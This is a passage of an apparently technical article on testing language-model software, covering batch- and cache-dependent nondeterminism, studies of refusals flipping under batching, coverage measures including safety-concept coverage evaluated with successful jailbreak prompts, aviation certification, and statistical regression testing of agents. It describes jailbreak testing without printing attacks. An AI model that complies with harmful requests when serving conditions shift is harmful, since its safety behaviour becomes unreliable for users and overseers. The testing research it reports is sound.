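With texts of 256 or 288 tokens, batching changed the logit gap at more than half of all positions, whatever the batch size. With texts of 320 or 384 tokens, it changed the gap at about 54% of positions in batches of 8 and 16, but at none in batches of 32. Most of these changes were too small to affect the top token. With texts of 512 tokens, batching changed nothing in batches of 8, 16 or 32. Where batching changed nothing, the kernel library probably happened to use the same order of addition as for a single request.

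Suppose a team tests its model on 512-token texts, finds that single requests and batches of 32 give bit-identical results, and concludes that its server is deterministic. Its customers then send 384-token messages, which the server handles eight at a time, and the outputs vary, which the team could not have predicted from its tests.

The choice of hardware can also hide this variation. The T4 has no built-in support for BF16 and fell back on batch-invariant code for that format, so the researchers at first found no variation. An Apple computer also gave identical results in tests where NVIDIA hardware did not. Developers who test a model on a laptop or an old GPU may therefore never see the variation that their customers will.

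*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B's complete answers to one prompt sent alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and alongside 127 other requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at token 58. A tester who tried only the single request and the two largest batches, which seems like a reasonable way to cover the extremes, would have missed the difference. One prompt can't show how common this is, but it does show that getting the same answer at low and high loads doesn't guarantee the same answer in between.

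### Refusals under batching

If the near-tie comes at the start of a reply, the way it is broken can determine whether the model refuses a request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), written by a single independent researcher, brings together four studies of this effect, all using greedy decoding.

In the first study, three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters each answered the same prompts under different batch conditions, and software labeled the answers. The labels changed for 0.51% of the safety tests, such as harmful requests, but for only 0.14% of the capability tests, which asked ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning. Refusals therefore seemed especially sensitive to batch conditions.

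A person read 63 of the answers whose safety labels had changed and found a real change in behavior in only 17. In the others, the software had usually mislabeled the answer, for example because a refusal was worded differently. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, which is close to the uncorrected rate for the capability tests. The correction rests on one reviewer's judgment, which no second reader checked. But it is a useful warning about automatic labels, because a scorer that reacts to wording will count harmless rewording as a change in safety.

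The second study extended the comparison to 15 models and found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels. They changed 0.94 times as often. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the kind of safety training didn't explain the differences. A better predictor was how often batching changed a model's output in any way. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered changes in the other direction by 159 to 81. These figures come from automatic scoring, so some of the changes are probably spurious here too.

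In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether a request's answer depends on which other requests share its batch. The study found no overall effect, but it could only have detected one of 4.7 percentage points or more, which is far larger than the rates in the other studies. Kadadekar confirmed from logs that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes that had a clear direction, 28 were toward the less safe answer. This imbalance is large but comes from few cases, so it deserves a larger study.

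In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases from the first study in which a label had changed, this time on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. With standard kernels, 22 of the 55 labels changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels changed and the answers were identical word for word. Kadadekar chose these cases because they had changed before, so 22 out of 55 is not a general failure rate. But the comparison is convincing evidence that, for these small models and this server software, the labels changed because the arithmetic depended on the batch.

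At a rate of 0.16%, batching would change one or two results in a test set of 1,000 harmful requests. That hardly affects a model's overall refusal rate. It matters more to someone investigating a single request, because the model may refuse it when the server is quiet and comply when the server is busy.

### Other things that change the arithmetic

Anything else that alters the order or precision of the sums can have the same effect. A different type of GPU may need a different kernel, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that a new version of PyTorch, the software library behind many models, can also change a result. When a model is too large for one chip, operators divide it among several, and each chip computes part of a sum. Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) that greedy answers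 can change with the number of chips. Kernels that are invariant to batch size don't solve this alone.

Caching is a less obvious cause. The support agent's instructions are the same for every customer, and during a conversation the agent sends the whole exchange to the model again at each step. To save time, servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins the same way. The reused numbers may differ slightly from new ones because the server computed them in groups of a different size.

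*Same Request, Different Answer* measured the effect on 80 tasks in which a model had to call software tools over several turns. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and requests ran one at a time, so other users' traffic couldn't affect the results. Turning the cache on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model, the number format and the server software. When the researchers restored the cache to the same condition before each run, the results repeated exactly. The cache is therefore part of the starting state, although the request doesn't include it and the server doesn't normally reset it between tests.

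The differences in text did not make results worse, at least in mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, one of these models gave a differently worded answer with the cache in 45% of cases, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. It answered 453 problems correctly without the cache and 459 with it. The models completed too few of the tool-calling tasks for a similar comparison.

### What users of commercial services see

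People who use a model through a company's servers can't see the batch size, the state of the cache or which GPU answered. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that the probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fluctuated over two weeks even though the prompt was always the single letter "x".

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) measured how much answers vary at temperature 0. They wrote 100 requests, each asking a model to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, and sent the full set ten times over two days to models from four providers, for a total of 4,000 calls. Between rounds on the same day, the share of requests that got an identical ranking was typically 88% for DeepSeek, 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 78% for Qwen and 74% for Mistral. Rounds on different days agreed about as well as rounds a few hours apart, so the variation didn't come from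 an overnight update.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. Many of the solutions were almost equally good, and a single swap anywhere in a list of ten counted as a different ranking. In an earlier round of the same test with Qwen, 80% of the complete rankings matched, but the top choice matched 95% of the time. Zhu and Zhang stress that nobody outside the companies can tell whether batching, caching or something else caused the differences.

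A fixed seed doesn't help at temperature 0. In October 2026 the German testing company trendig published *Ich habe versucht, ein Sprachmodell dazu zu bringen, sich zu wiederholen* ("I tried to make a language model repeat itself"), an experiment with 600 calls to GPT-4.1 mini, made one after another. In it, 100 calls at temperature 0 gave between 27 and 30 different answers, with or without a seed. At temperature 1, all 100 answers were different without a seed, and a fixed seed reduced the number to 26. The seed removed the variation from random draws, leaving about as much as there was at temperature 0.

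At temperature 1, the support agent looks up the order if the random number is below 0.665, so a seed that supplies 0.66 should always lead to a lookup. But if rounding lowers the logit for "look up" by 0.0625, the cutoff falls to 0.651, and the agent sends the customer to a person even though the random number is still 0.66.

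## Why structural coverage says little about a language model

The same refund message can lead the support agent either to look up the order or to escalate the case, so a record of the code a test ran doesn't show what code it will run next time. Structural coverage would reveal little about a language model even if its outputs never varied, because hardly any of the model's behavior is specified in its code. Both problems are easiest to see in aviation, where the software standard requires more coverage when a failure would be more dangerous.

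### Statements, decisions and conditions

Engineers who follow that standard derive their tests from the requirements and only then measure which code the tests ran. They must explain any code that no test reached. The tests may have missed a requirement, the requirements may be incomplete, or the code may not belong in the program. In the dosing program, the ceiling code only needs another test. But if the program also contains a leftover routine that doubles the dose, no test based on the requirements will reach it, and the remedy is to delete it.

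The measures differ in how detailed they are. Suppose a shop issues a refund if A and (B or C), where A means that the complaint is justified, B that the order is less than 30 days old, and C that the item is under warranty. Each letter is a condition, and the whole expression is a decision.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line at least once. A single test with a justified complaint about a recent order does that here, because it runs both the check and the refund. That test would still pass if the programmer had forgotten condition A and the shop were refunding everyone with a recent order.

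Decision coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false. Adding a test with an unjustified complaint about a recent order achieves this and would expose the missing A. But if the programmer had forgotten the warranty and written "A and B", both tests would still pass.

MC/DC also requires evidence that each condition matters. For every condition, the suite must contain two tests in which that condition changes, the others stay the same, and the decision changes too. Four tests are enough for the refund rule:

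| Test | A: justified | B: recent | C: warranty | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFT and TFF only in C. TFT exposes the forgotten warranty, because "A and B" would refuse that refund. MC/DC therefore needs four of the eight possible combinations of three conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, and MC/DC can need as few as 11.

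The aviation standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. It sets the required coverage by the worst effect that a failure of the software could have:

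| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

### When one condition is a model's verdict

Now let a language model decide A by reading the customer's message. B and C still come from the shop's database, where the tester can set them exactly. For A, the tester can only choose a message that usually gets the verdict the test needs. Suppose each of the four messages gets it 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four verdicts come out as needed is

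$$0.95^4 = 0.8145$$

so the suite attains MC/DC on only about 81% of runs. (It would also do so if TTF and FTF happened to swap verdicts, but that adds just 0.2 percentage points.) A product with 20 such decisions, each with its own four tests, would attain full MC/DC on fewer than 2% of runs.

All the tests can pass without achieving the coverage. In about 4% of runs, the only wrong verdict is on TFF. The shop refuses that refund anyway, since the order is old and has no warranty, so all four tests pass. But the pairs for B and C both include TFF, and without it the suite hasn't shown the effect of either condition.

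A team could run the suite again and merge the records. After two runs, the chance that every needed combination has occurred is about 99%. But merged coverage depends on how many times the team repeats the tests, even though the product stays the same. If the agent enters a piece of error-handling code on one run in 50, then 20 repetitions have a 33% chance of covering that code and 200 repetitions have a 98% chance.

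The team could instead replace the model with a test double that always returns the verdict the test needs. The suite then achieves MC/DC on every run, and each pair of tests again shows that one condition in the refund rule independently affects the outcome. This is a sound way to test the shop's own code, but it doesn't test whether the model gives the right verdicts. To use coverage for that, the team would have to look inside the model.

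### One test can run all the code

In ordinary software, different behavior usually comes from different code, but a language model runs practically the same code for every request. For each token, the program multiplies a list of numbers by the weights of each layer in turn and applies a few fixed functions. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that the developers set by training. A request for a refund and a request for bomb-making instructions go through the same multiplications, and the model refuses only the second because the resulting numbers are different. The program has no line for refusing harmful requests, so a coverage report can't show that the tests never triggered a refusal.

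Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

A tester might need several batch sizes and text lengths to run every line of a commercial language model's code, because the kernels on its servers may split their sums differently for small and large batches. Some large models also use only part of their weights for each token, though the same code can handle every part. Neither complication helps the tester much, because the extra branches depend on the size of the job, and both harmful and harmless requests can be any size.

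This failure would remain even if the model were deterministic. A tester who has run AlexNet on the unaltered image of a school bus has already covered the code that will classify the altered image as an ostrich. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of the networks they discuss as neither random nor unpredictable. They object to coverage because it can no longer distinguish a thorough test suite from a poor one.

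With a language model, structural coverage loses both of its uses, which are finding missing tests and finding unintended functions. The first test already produces full coverage, so the report can't show which tests are missing. In conventional code, an unreached line was one of the best clues to unintended behaviour, but whatever a model has learned by accident sits in the same weights as everything it was meant to learn. EASA's guidance on machine learning lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges.

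### Counting neurons instead of lines

If lines of code are the wrong thing to count, perhaps the tester can count parts of the network. A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and its value for a given input is its activation. DeepXplore, a testing tool that Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, counted a neuron as covered once some test had pushed its activation above a threshold. For a test suite *D* and a network with *N* neurons, neuron coverage is

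$$\mathrm{NC}(D) = \frac{\left|\{\,n : \max_{x \in D} a_n(x) > t\,\}\right|}{N}$$

where *a*ₙ(*x*) is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *t* is the threshold.

Other researchers soon refined the idea. Some divided each neuron's usual range into intervals and counted how many the tests had reached. Others counted activations outside the range seen in training. Sign-sign coverage, a counterpart to MC/DC, requires finding two inputs for which only one neuron in a layer changes sign and a chosen neuron in the next layer also changes sign. The computation this takes grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons, so the method is poorly suited to language models.

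Structural coverage is less informative for a language model than for code because nobody assigned a purpose to each neuron. A programmer wrote each line of code for a reason, so if the tests miss a line, somebody can explain what it is for. A tester who finds a neuron that no test activates learns neither which requirement to test next nor whether anything is wrong.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven variants of neuron coverage on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. Under the simplest variant, 5,000 ordinary inputs covered 100% of BERT's neurons and 96.6% of Llama 2's with a threshold of 0.25, but 83.0% and 37.1% with a threshold of 0.75. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the threshold, and no requirement specifies which threshold to use.

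Their main experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. They started with inputs that a model classified correctly and altered the text slightly. Some alterations didn't change the model's answer, as when "How" became "Htow" in a question. Others did, as when "medicine" became "medicwne" and the model wrongly judged two different questions to be equivalent. The researchers then added either the harmless alterations or an equal number of harmful ones to the original inputs and compared the coverage.

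Inputs that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32% more than inputs that didn't (another passage of the paper gives 0.28% per case), so coverage is a poor guide to faults. In models of the type used for chatbots, for example, one of the out-of-range measures, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.218 with harmless alterations and by 0.226 with harmful ones. Almost any new text would have raised the score about as much.

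Coverage did sometimes differ between harmful and harmless alterations. In that same type of model, simple neuron coverage at the 0.75 threshold rose by 0.041 with the harmful alterations and 0.019 with the harmless ones, a statistically significant difference. But a tester who saw coverage rise by a few points could not tell whether the new tests had found errors or misspellings.

Coverage worked better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues built suites at least as large as the original by making small changes to a few of its texts, then checked whether these suites had lower coverage than the more varied original. On classification tasks, they did in 26 of 33 settings. In a similar test, suites with a better balance of categories had higher coverage in 30 of 33 settings.

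Coverage also helped somewhat in the search for failures. Of 10,000 inputs made by random changes to text, 1,589 fooled the model. When the researchers kept and further altered the inputs that raised any of three coverage measures, 2,045 of 10,000 did, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but the counts in its results support the higher figure.) With simple neuron coverage alone, the gain was 0.15 points. The comparison held the number of inputs fixed, not computing time, so it doesn't show whether random changes would have caught up if the researchers had spent the extra time on more of them.

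### Coverage of safety concepts

Neuron coverage treats every neuron alike, although most presumably have little to do with any particular risk. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage only along directions inside the model that relate to safety.

They first give the model about 100 harmful prompts and record the numbers in its middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these records differ most. For a new prompt *x*, the score on direction *j* is

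$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

where *h*(*x*) is the record for that prompt, *μ*₀ is the average record of the harmful prompts, and *v*ⱼ is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. Another counts the pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together, on the theory that attacks often combine several ideas.

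To test the method, the researchers started with a suite of harmful prompts and added the same number of new prompts of various kinds. The table shows how much, in percent, this raised the average of the RACC measures and the average of five neuron-level measures on two collections of harmful prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
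|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Rewordings of old prompts | 1.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| Harmless instructions | 0.8 | 21.6 | 2.7 | 43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

Adding harmless instructions raised the neuron-level scores more than twice as much as adding successful jailbreaks did, so a safety tester guided by those scores would have favored the harmless instructions. RACC ranked the jailbreaks first and the harmless instructions last. Simple neuron coverage hardly changed in any of these tests because it was already at 99% or more before the researchers added anything.

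The difference affects the choice of tests. In another experiment, each method chose half of a pool of prompts in which half were useful and the rest were rewordings or harmless instructions. On SorryBench, 70.0% of the prompts that RACC chose were useful, against 25.3% for the neuron-level measures. The neuron-level measures therefore did worse than random choice, which would have averaged 50%.

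These results are encouraging, but RACC had some advantages in the tests. Wei and colleagues took the prompts that defined the directions from the same collections as the test prompts. The main experiments used three models of about 7 billion parameters, with one further check at 13 billion. Like all measures of this kind, RACC also needs access to the numbers inside the model, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

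A deeper limitation is that RACC can only measure coverage of the harms included in the first set of prompts. When the researchers tested it with categories of harm outside that set, the average score fell by 25%. They count this in its favor, since it shows that the measure tracks the intended concepts. But a list of known harms can't reveal a behavior that nobody suspected, the way statement coverage can reveal an unsuspected dose-doubling routine.

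RACC also scores the prompts rather than the answers. This makes it steadier than MC/DC with a sampled verdict, because the model processes a prompt without any random sampling. It also means a test suite can score high without showing how often the model refuses. The requests that got varying labels in Larsen's experiments would have got about the same coverage score on every attempt.

### What aviation regulators ask for instead

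The European and American regulators have not tried to make structural coverage work for neural networks. EASA's approach is learning assurance. In the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, this means planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new and disturbed inputs.

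Developers must document where the training data came from and show that it suits the conditions in which the system will operate. They must measure performance on separate data and put a numerical bound on how much worse the system could do on unseen inputs. They must also keep the hardware and software consistent with what they validated, and analyze the effect of any change. This last requirement would matter for a language model, since a new type of GPU can be enough to change an answer.

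The guidance is not yet binding. EASA describes the current version, from March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will for now accept learned components only below Levels A and B.

The FAA has started from individual products. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in what it calls an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present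 the project as proof that existing processes can certify new kinds of algorithm.

That is fair, but the adviser is Level D software. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at that level, so the project didn't have to find a substitute for it.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, consider three uses for a neural network they designed to find runway signs in camera images. If it only helps to read signs aloud to the pilot, it is Level D, and they argue that it can meet the existing objectives. If it can also brake the aircraft, it is Level C. If it helps to steer an aircraft without a pilot, it is Level B or A. The required structural coverage would rise from none at Level D to full MC/DC at Level A, even if the network and its code were the same in all three uses. But one image could run nearly all of that code, so the stricter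 requirement would add almost no evidence about the signs the network misreads.

Their requirements for the network differ from those for a dosing program. One is an average detection precision above 95%, a figure the researchers chose arbitrarily for the example. A single reading of a sign, right or wrong, can't show whether the network meets such a requirement, so the developers need a statistical argument from many test images.

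Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard, ED-324 (also known as ARP6983), for aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning. Slides by the two bodies, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

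The first version of the standard will cover only models that learn from labeled examples before deployment and don't change afterward, and only up to Level C. It therefore excludes the levels where DO-178C requires decision coverage and MC/DC, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. Current chat models would probably fall outside the standard at any level, because their developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a later version.

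A model with frozen weights can still be nondeterministic, because freezing stops the model from learning during use but doesn't affect sampling or batching. The Qwen model that gave varying accounts of Richard Feynman had frozen weights throughout. A network like the cruise-level adviser can be much more consistent, since it needs no sampling and can run alone on a fixed computer. Its makers still can't use code coverage to show that they have tested it thoroughly.

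According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes. It also wants data that covers the whole range of valid inputs, which is coverage of the situations the system will face rather than of its code.

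Engineers can specify the valid flight conditions for a cruise-level adviser, but they would find it much harder to define complete coverage for a support agent that accepts any message a customer types.

### Language models as testing tools

Aviation's older standard, DO-178B, did make determinism an explicit condition in its rules for engineers' software tools. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. Qualification means evidence that the tool is at least as dependable as the step it replaces. The first criterion summarized in an FAA order (2003) is that "only deterministic tools may be qualified". This applied both to tools that produce airborne software and to those that only check it.

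The order's examples of checking tools include one that writes test cases from the requirements and one that runs the tests and decides whether they pass. Developers now use language models for both jobs. Larsen's judge, which sampled its labels, did the second job. Under the DO-178B rule, such a judge apparently could not have been qualified if engineers relied on its labels alone. They could have used it without qualification by confirming every label by other means, but it would then have saved them little work.

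## Why regression tests stop giving a clear pass or fail

A judge that samples its labels is a particular problem in regression testing. A team usually stores the program's output on a chosen input as the expected result and, after a change, checks whether the output is still the same. If it isn't, whoever made the change has to explain the difference.

This works for the dosing program, where 300 milligrams must stay 300 milligrams. It goes wrong with the support agent because an exact comparison rejects good answers, and even with a better oracle, a new failure may be due to chance rather than the change.

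### Answers that never match the stored one

A model may rarely repeat a stored answer word for word, as the 80 different accounts of Richard Feynman showed, so teams loosen the test oracle. They often check only the output's structure, such as whether it names a permitted tool and gives an amount in the right format. This check tolerates rewording, but it would also accept a refund of $4,000 on a $40 order. For an agent, it is usually better to ignore the prose and check whether the agent called the right tool for the right order and amount, which ordinary code can do exactly.

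That solves the first problem but not the second, because the action also varies between runs. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish atomic oracles, which judge one run, from aggregated oracles, which combine the results of several. They examined six popular open-source frameworks for testing language model software, including DeepEval and Promptfoo. Some report a pass rate over a set of inputs, but none has an explicit way to combine results from repeated runs of the same input.

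### Failures without a fault

If 200 independent tests each pass 99% of the time, the chance that they all pass together is

$$0.99^{200} = 0.134$$

A team that requires every test to pass before a release would see the suite fail on about 87% of runs, even if nobody had changed anything.

A single failure is also weak evidence against the latest change. Suppose a test normally passes 95% of the time, but one change in 50 damages the behavior it checks and lowers the pass rate to 50%. Out of 1,000 changes, the 20 damaging ones will cause about 10 failures, and the 980 harmless ones will cause about 49. Only about 17% of the failures come from damaging changes. The other 10 damaging changes pass the test and go out to customers.

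Developers who learn that most failures mean nothing tend to stop investigating them, or they run the test again and hope.

### When a retry is fair

Flaky tests are an old problem. According to research that *AgentAssay* cites, 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects are flaky. A usual remedy is to rerun a failed test automatically and accept it if any attempt passes. If a test fails 30% of the time, the chance that it passes at least once in three attempts is

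$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$$

| True failure rate | Passes on the first attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |

If a prompt change raises an agent's failure rate from 5% to 30%, six times as many customers get the wrong result. But if a test passes whenever at least one of three attempts succeeds, the share of passing tests falls by less than three percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice.

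Whether a retry is defensible depends on what caused the variation. If the test harness, the software that runs the tests, loses its connection to a test database, the failed run provides no evidence about the product, so a retry replaces a bad measurement with a good one. But if the agent issued an unjustified refund, the first run was already a good measurement. With a real customer, the agent would not have had two more attempts, and the shop would have lost the money.

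*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that developers often can't tell whether a failure comes from a genuine defect, a "sampling artifact" or the environment. But if the test uses the same settings as the product, customers' outputs are sampled in the same way, so a failure caused by sampling is a genuine defect that occurs some of the time. Failures caused by an overloaded model server are harder to classify, because customers may run into them too. It seems best to count these separately instead of retrying until they disappear.

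Some products have their own retries. If the support agent asks the model again whenever the output is malformed, a test should run that whole loop and count it as one attempt. But the product can only retry after failures it detects, and a check for malformed output won't catch an unjustified refund that is correctly formatted.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much retries can raise a coding agent's success rate by having agents attempt 500 real software repairs ten times each. Devstral 2, with a simple set of tools, solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. From the ten runs, they estimated that it would solve 76.2% at least once in five attempts, but only 49.1% all five times. For a weaker agent, DeepSWE-preview, the three figures were 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5%. The at-least-once figure is relevant if something reliable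 can pick out the successful attempt, as a good set of unit tests sometimes can, but it greatly overstates the success rate for a user who gets one attempt.

### Comparing pass rates

The statistical alternative is to run each version many times and compare how often it passes. The number of runs depends mostly on how small a fall the team wants to detect. If *p*₁ is the old pass rate, *p*₂ the new one and *p̄* their average, each version needs about

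$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. The constant *z*_α controls false alarms. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which will wrongly report a difference in 5% of comparisons where there is none. The constant *z*_β controls missed changes, and 0.842 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change of the stated size four times out of five.

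Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 90% takes 435 runs per version, or 870 in all. Detecting a fall to 80% takes only 76 runs per version, but detecting a fall to 94% takes more than 8,000. A team that looks only for falls can use a one-sided test, which reduces the 435 to about 340.

With too few runs, finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that the agent hasn't got worse. If the team ran each version 50 times, it would detect the fall from 95% to 90% only about one time in seven. *AgentAssay* therefore allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". Suppose the agent must pass at least 85% of the time, and 45 of 50 runs pass. The 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is about 79% to 96%, which includes rates below 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If 180 of 200 runs pass, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%, and the agent passes because the lower end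 is just above 85%.

The runs must also be independent, but greedy runs on an idle server may not be. *AgentAssay* warns that some providers also store answers to identical requests and return them again.

The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues gives the best measurement of how much agents vary in practice. It tested three open-weight models with two sets of tools and two temperature settings per model, for a total of 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted the same 500 tasks ten times with nothing changed, which made 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not prevent this variation. One configuration at that setting solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

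The standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20. A team that runs each version once over all 500 tasks therefore can't distinguish a 3-point fall from chance. These agents solved at most about 64% of the tasks on average. Scores near 100% have less room to vary, so a stronger agent may well be steadier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends that teams measure the spread for their own product, which they can do by comparing a version with itself.

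### Getting by with fewer runs

Teams can use fewer test runs by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Otherwise, one version may do worse just because it got more of the prompts that are hard for any version. In a paired comparison, only the prompts on which the results differ help show which version is better.

Suppose a change makes 6% of all prompts go from passing to failing and 1% go from failing to passing. The pass rate falls by 5 points, as before, but a paired test needs only about 220 prompts, each run once on each version, which is about half the 435 needed without pairing. If failures are instead random, with every prompt having a 95% chance of passing on the old version and 90% on the new one, the versions will disagree on about 14% of prompts, and pairing won't reduce the number of prompts needed.

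*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Comparing two versions on the same questions, called pairing, can remove much of the data noise. To reduce the prediction noise, a team has to run each prompt several times and average the results.

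A team can also save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. But it can't run an ordinary significance test after every batch and stop when the result crosses the 5% line, because every check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use a sequential test from clinical trials, which sets a stricter threshold for every check to keep the overall rate at 5%. In the recorded results of 206 models that handle both images and text, evaluators who accepted a margin of 2.5 points either way could skip 80% of the test examples.

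*AgentAssay* uses an older method, the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score. Suppose the old version is known to pass 95% of the time, and the team wants to know whether the new one has fallen to 90%. The score starts at zero and changes after every run:

$$\text{pass: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} = -0.054 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} = +0.693$$

One failure therefore outweighs twelve passes. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the fall, the team accepts the new version when the score drops to −1.56 and rejects it when the score reaches 2.77. Twenty-nine straight passes are enough to accept it, and four straight failures are enough to reject it. On average the test takes about 80 to 90 runs, compared with about 150 for a test of fixed length. (Both numbers are lower than 435 because the team treats the old pass rate as known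 and looks only for a fall.)

*AgentAssay* reports that this method needed 22 runs instead of 100 in its experiment. But the agents passed every run, which is close to the best case for early stopping. Nobody had deliberately made a version worse, so the result doesn't show that the method would catch a fall in the pass rate. A second method in the paper compares "fingerprints" of behavior, such as the number of tokens and steps in a run. The paper gives its power as 86% in one place and 79% in another. Both figures measure sensitivity to changes in behavior, and an agent can change how many tokens it uses without getting worse. The planned tests with deliberately damaged agents would be much more informative.

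Another 2026 study, *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, estimates an agent's full benchmark score from part of a run. It too leaves missed regressions and false alarms to future work.

### Many comparisons at once

If a team checks each of its 200 tests for a decline at the 5% level, it should expect 10 false alarms after a change that had no effect. A simple but strict correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting a drop in one test's pass rate from 95% to 90% then takes about 1,120 runs per version instead of 435. *AgentAssay* uses the Holm-Bonferroni method, which applies this strict threshold to the most significant result and progressively looser ones to the rest. This method is never less sensitive than the simple correction, but the number of runs needed stays on the same scale.

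Running each test many times can be prohibitively expensive. *AgentAssay* gives the example of 50 tests with 100 runs each, where a complex agent costs $5 to $15 per run, so one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Short tasks are far cheaper, and the paper's own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total.

In conventional software, teams save money by rerunning only the tests that a change could affect, which they can often identify from the code. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* notes that teams can't tell from a change to an agent which questions the change affects. For example, a new sentence about warranties in the support agent's instructions might alter how the agent handles late parcels.

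One compromise is to compare groups of related prompts. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an earlier argument by Ma and colleagues that single prompts are too fine a unit for regression testing and the whole suite is too coarse. They propose slices, which are sets of prompts with related meanings on which the model performs about equally well or badly. Suppose complaints about damaged goods make up 5% of the suite, and their pass rate falls from 95% to 55%. The overall rate falls by only 2 points, which might be mistaken for chance variation, but comparing that slice alone would reveal the drop after a few dozen runs. Testing 10 slices instead of 200 prompts also requires a much smaller correction for false alarms.

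### Checking relations between answers

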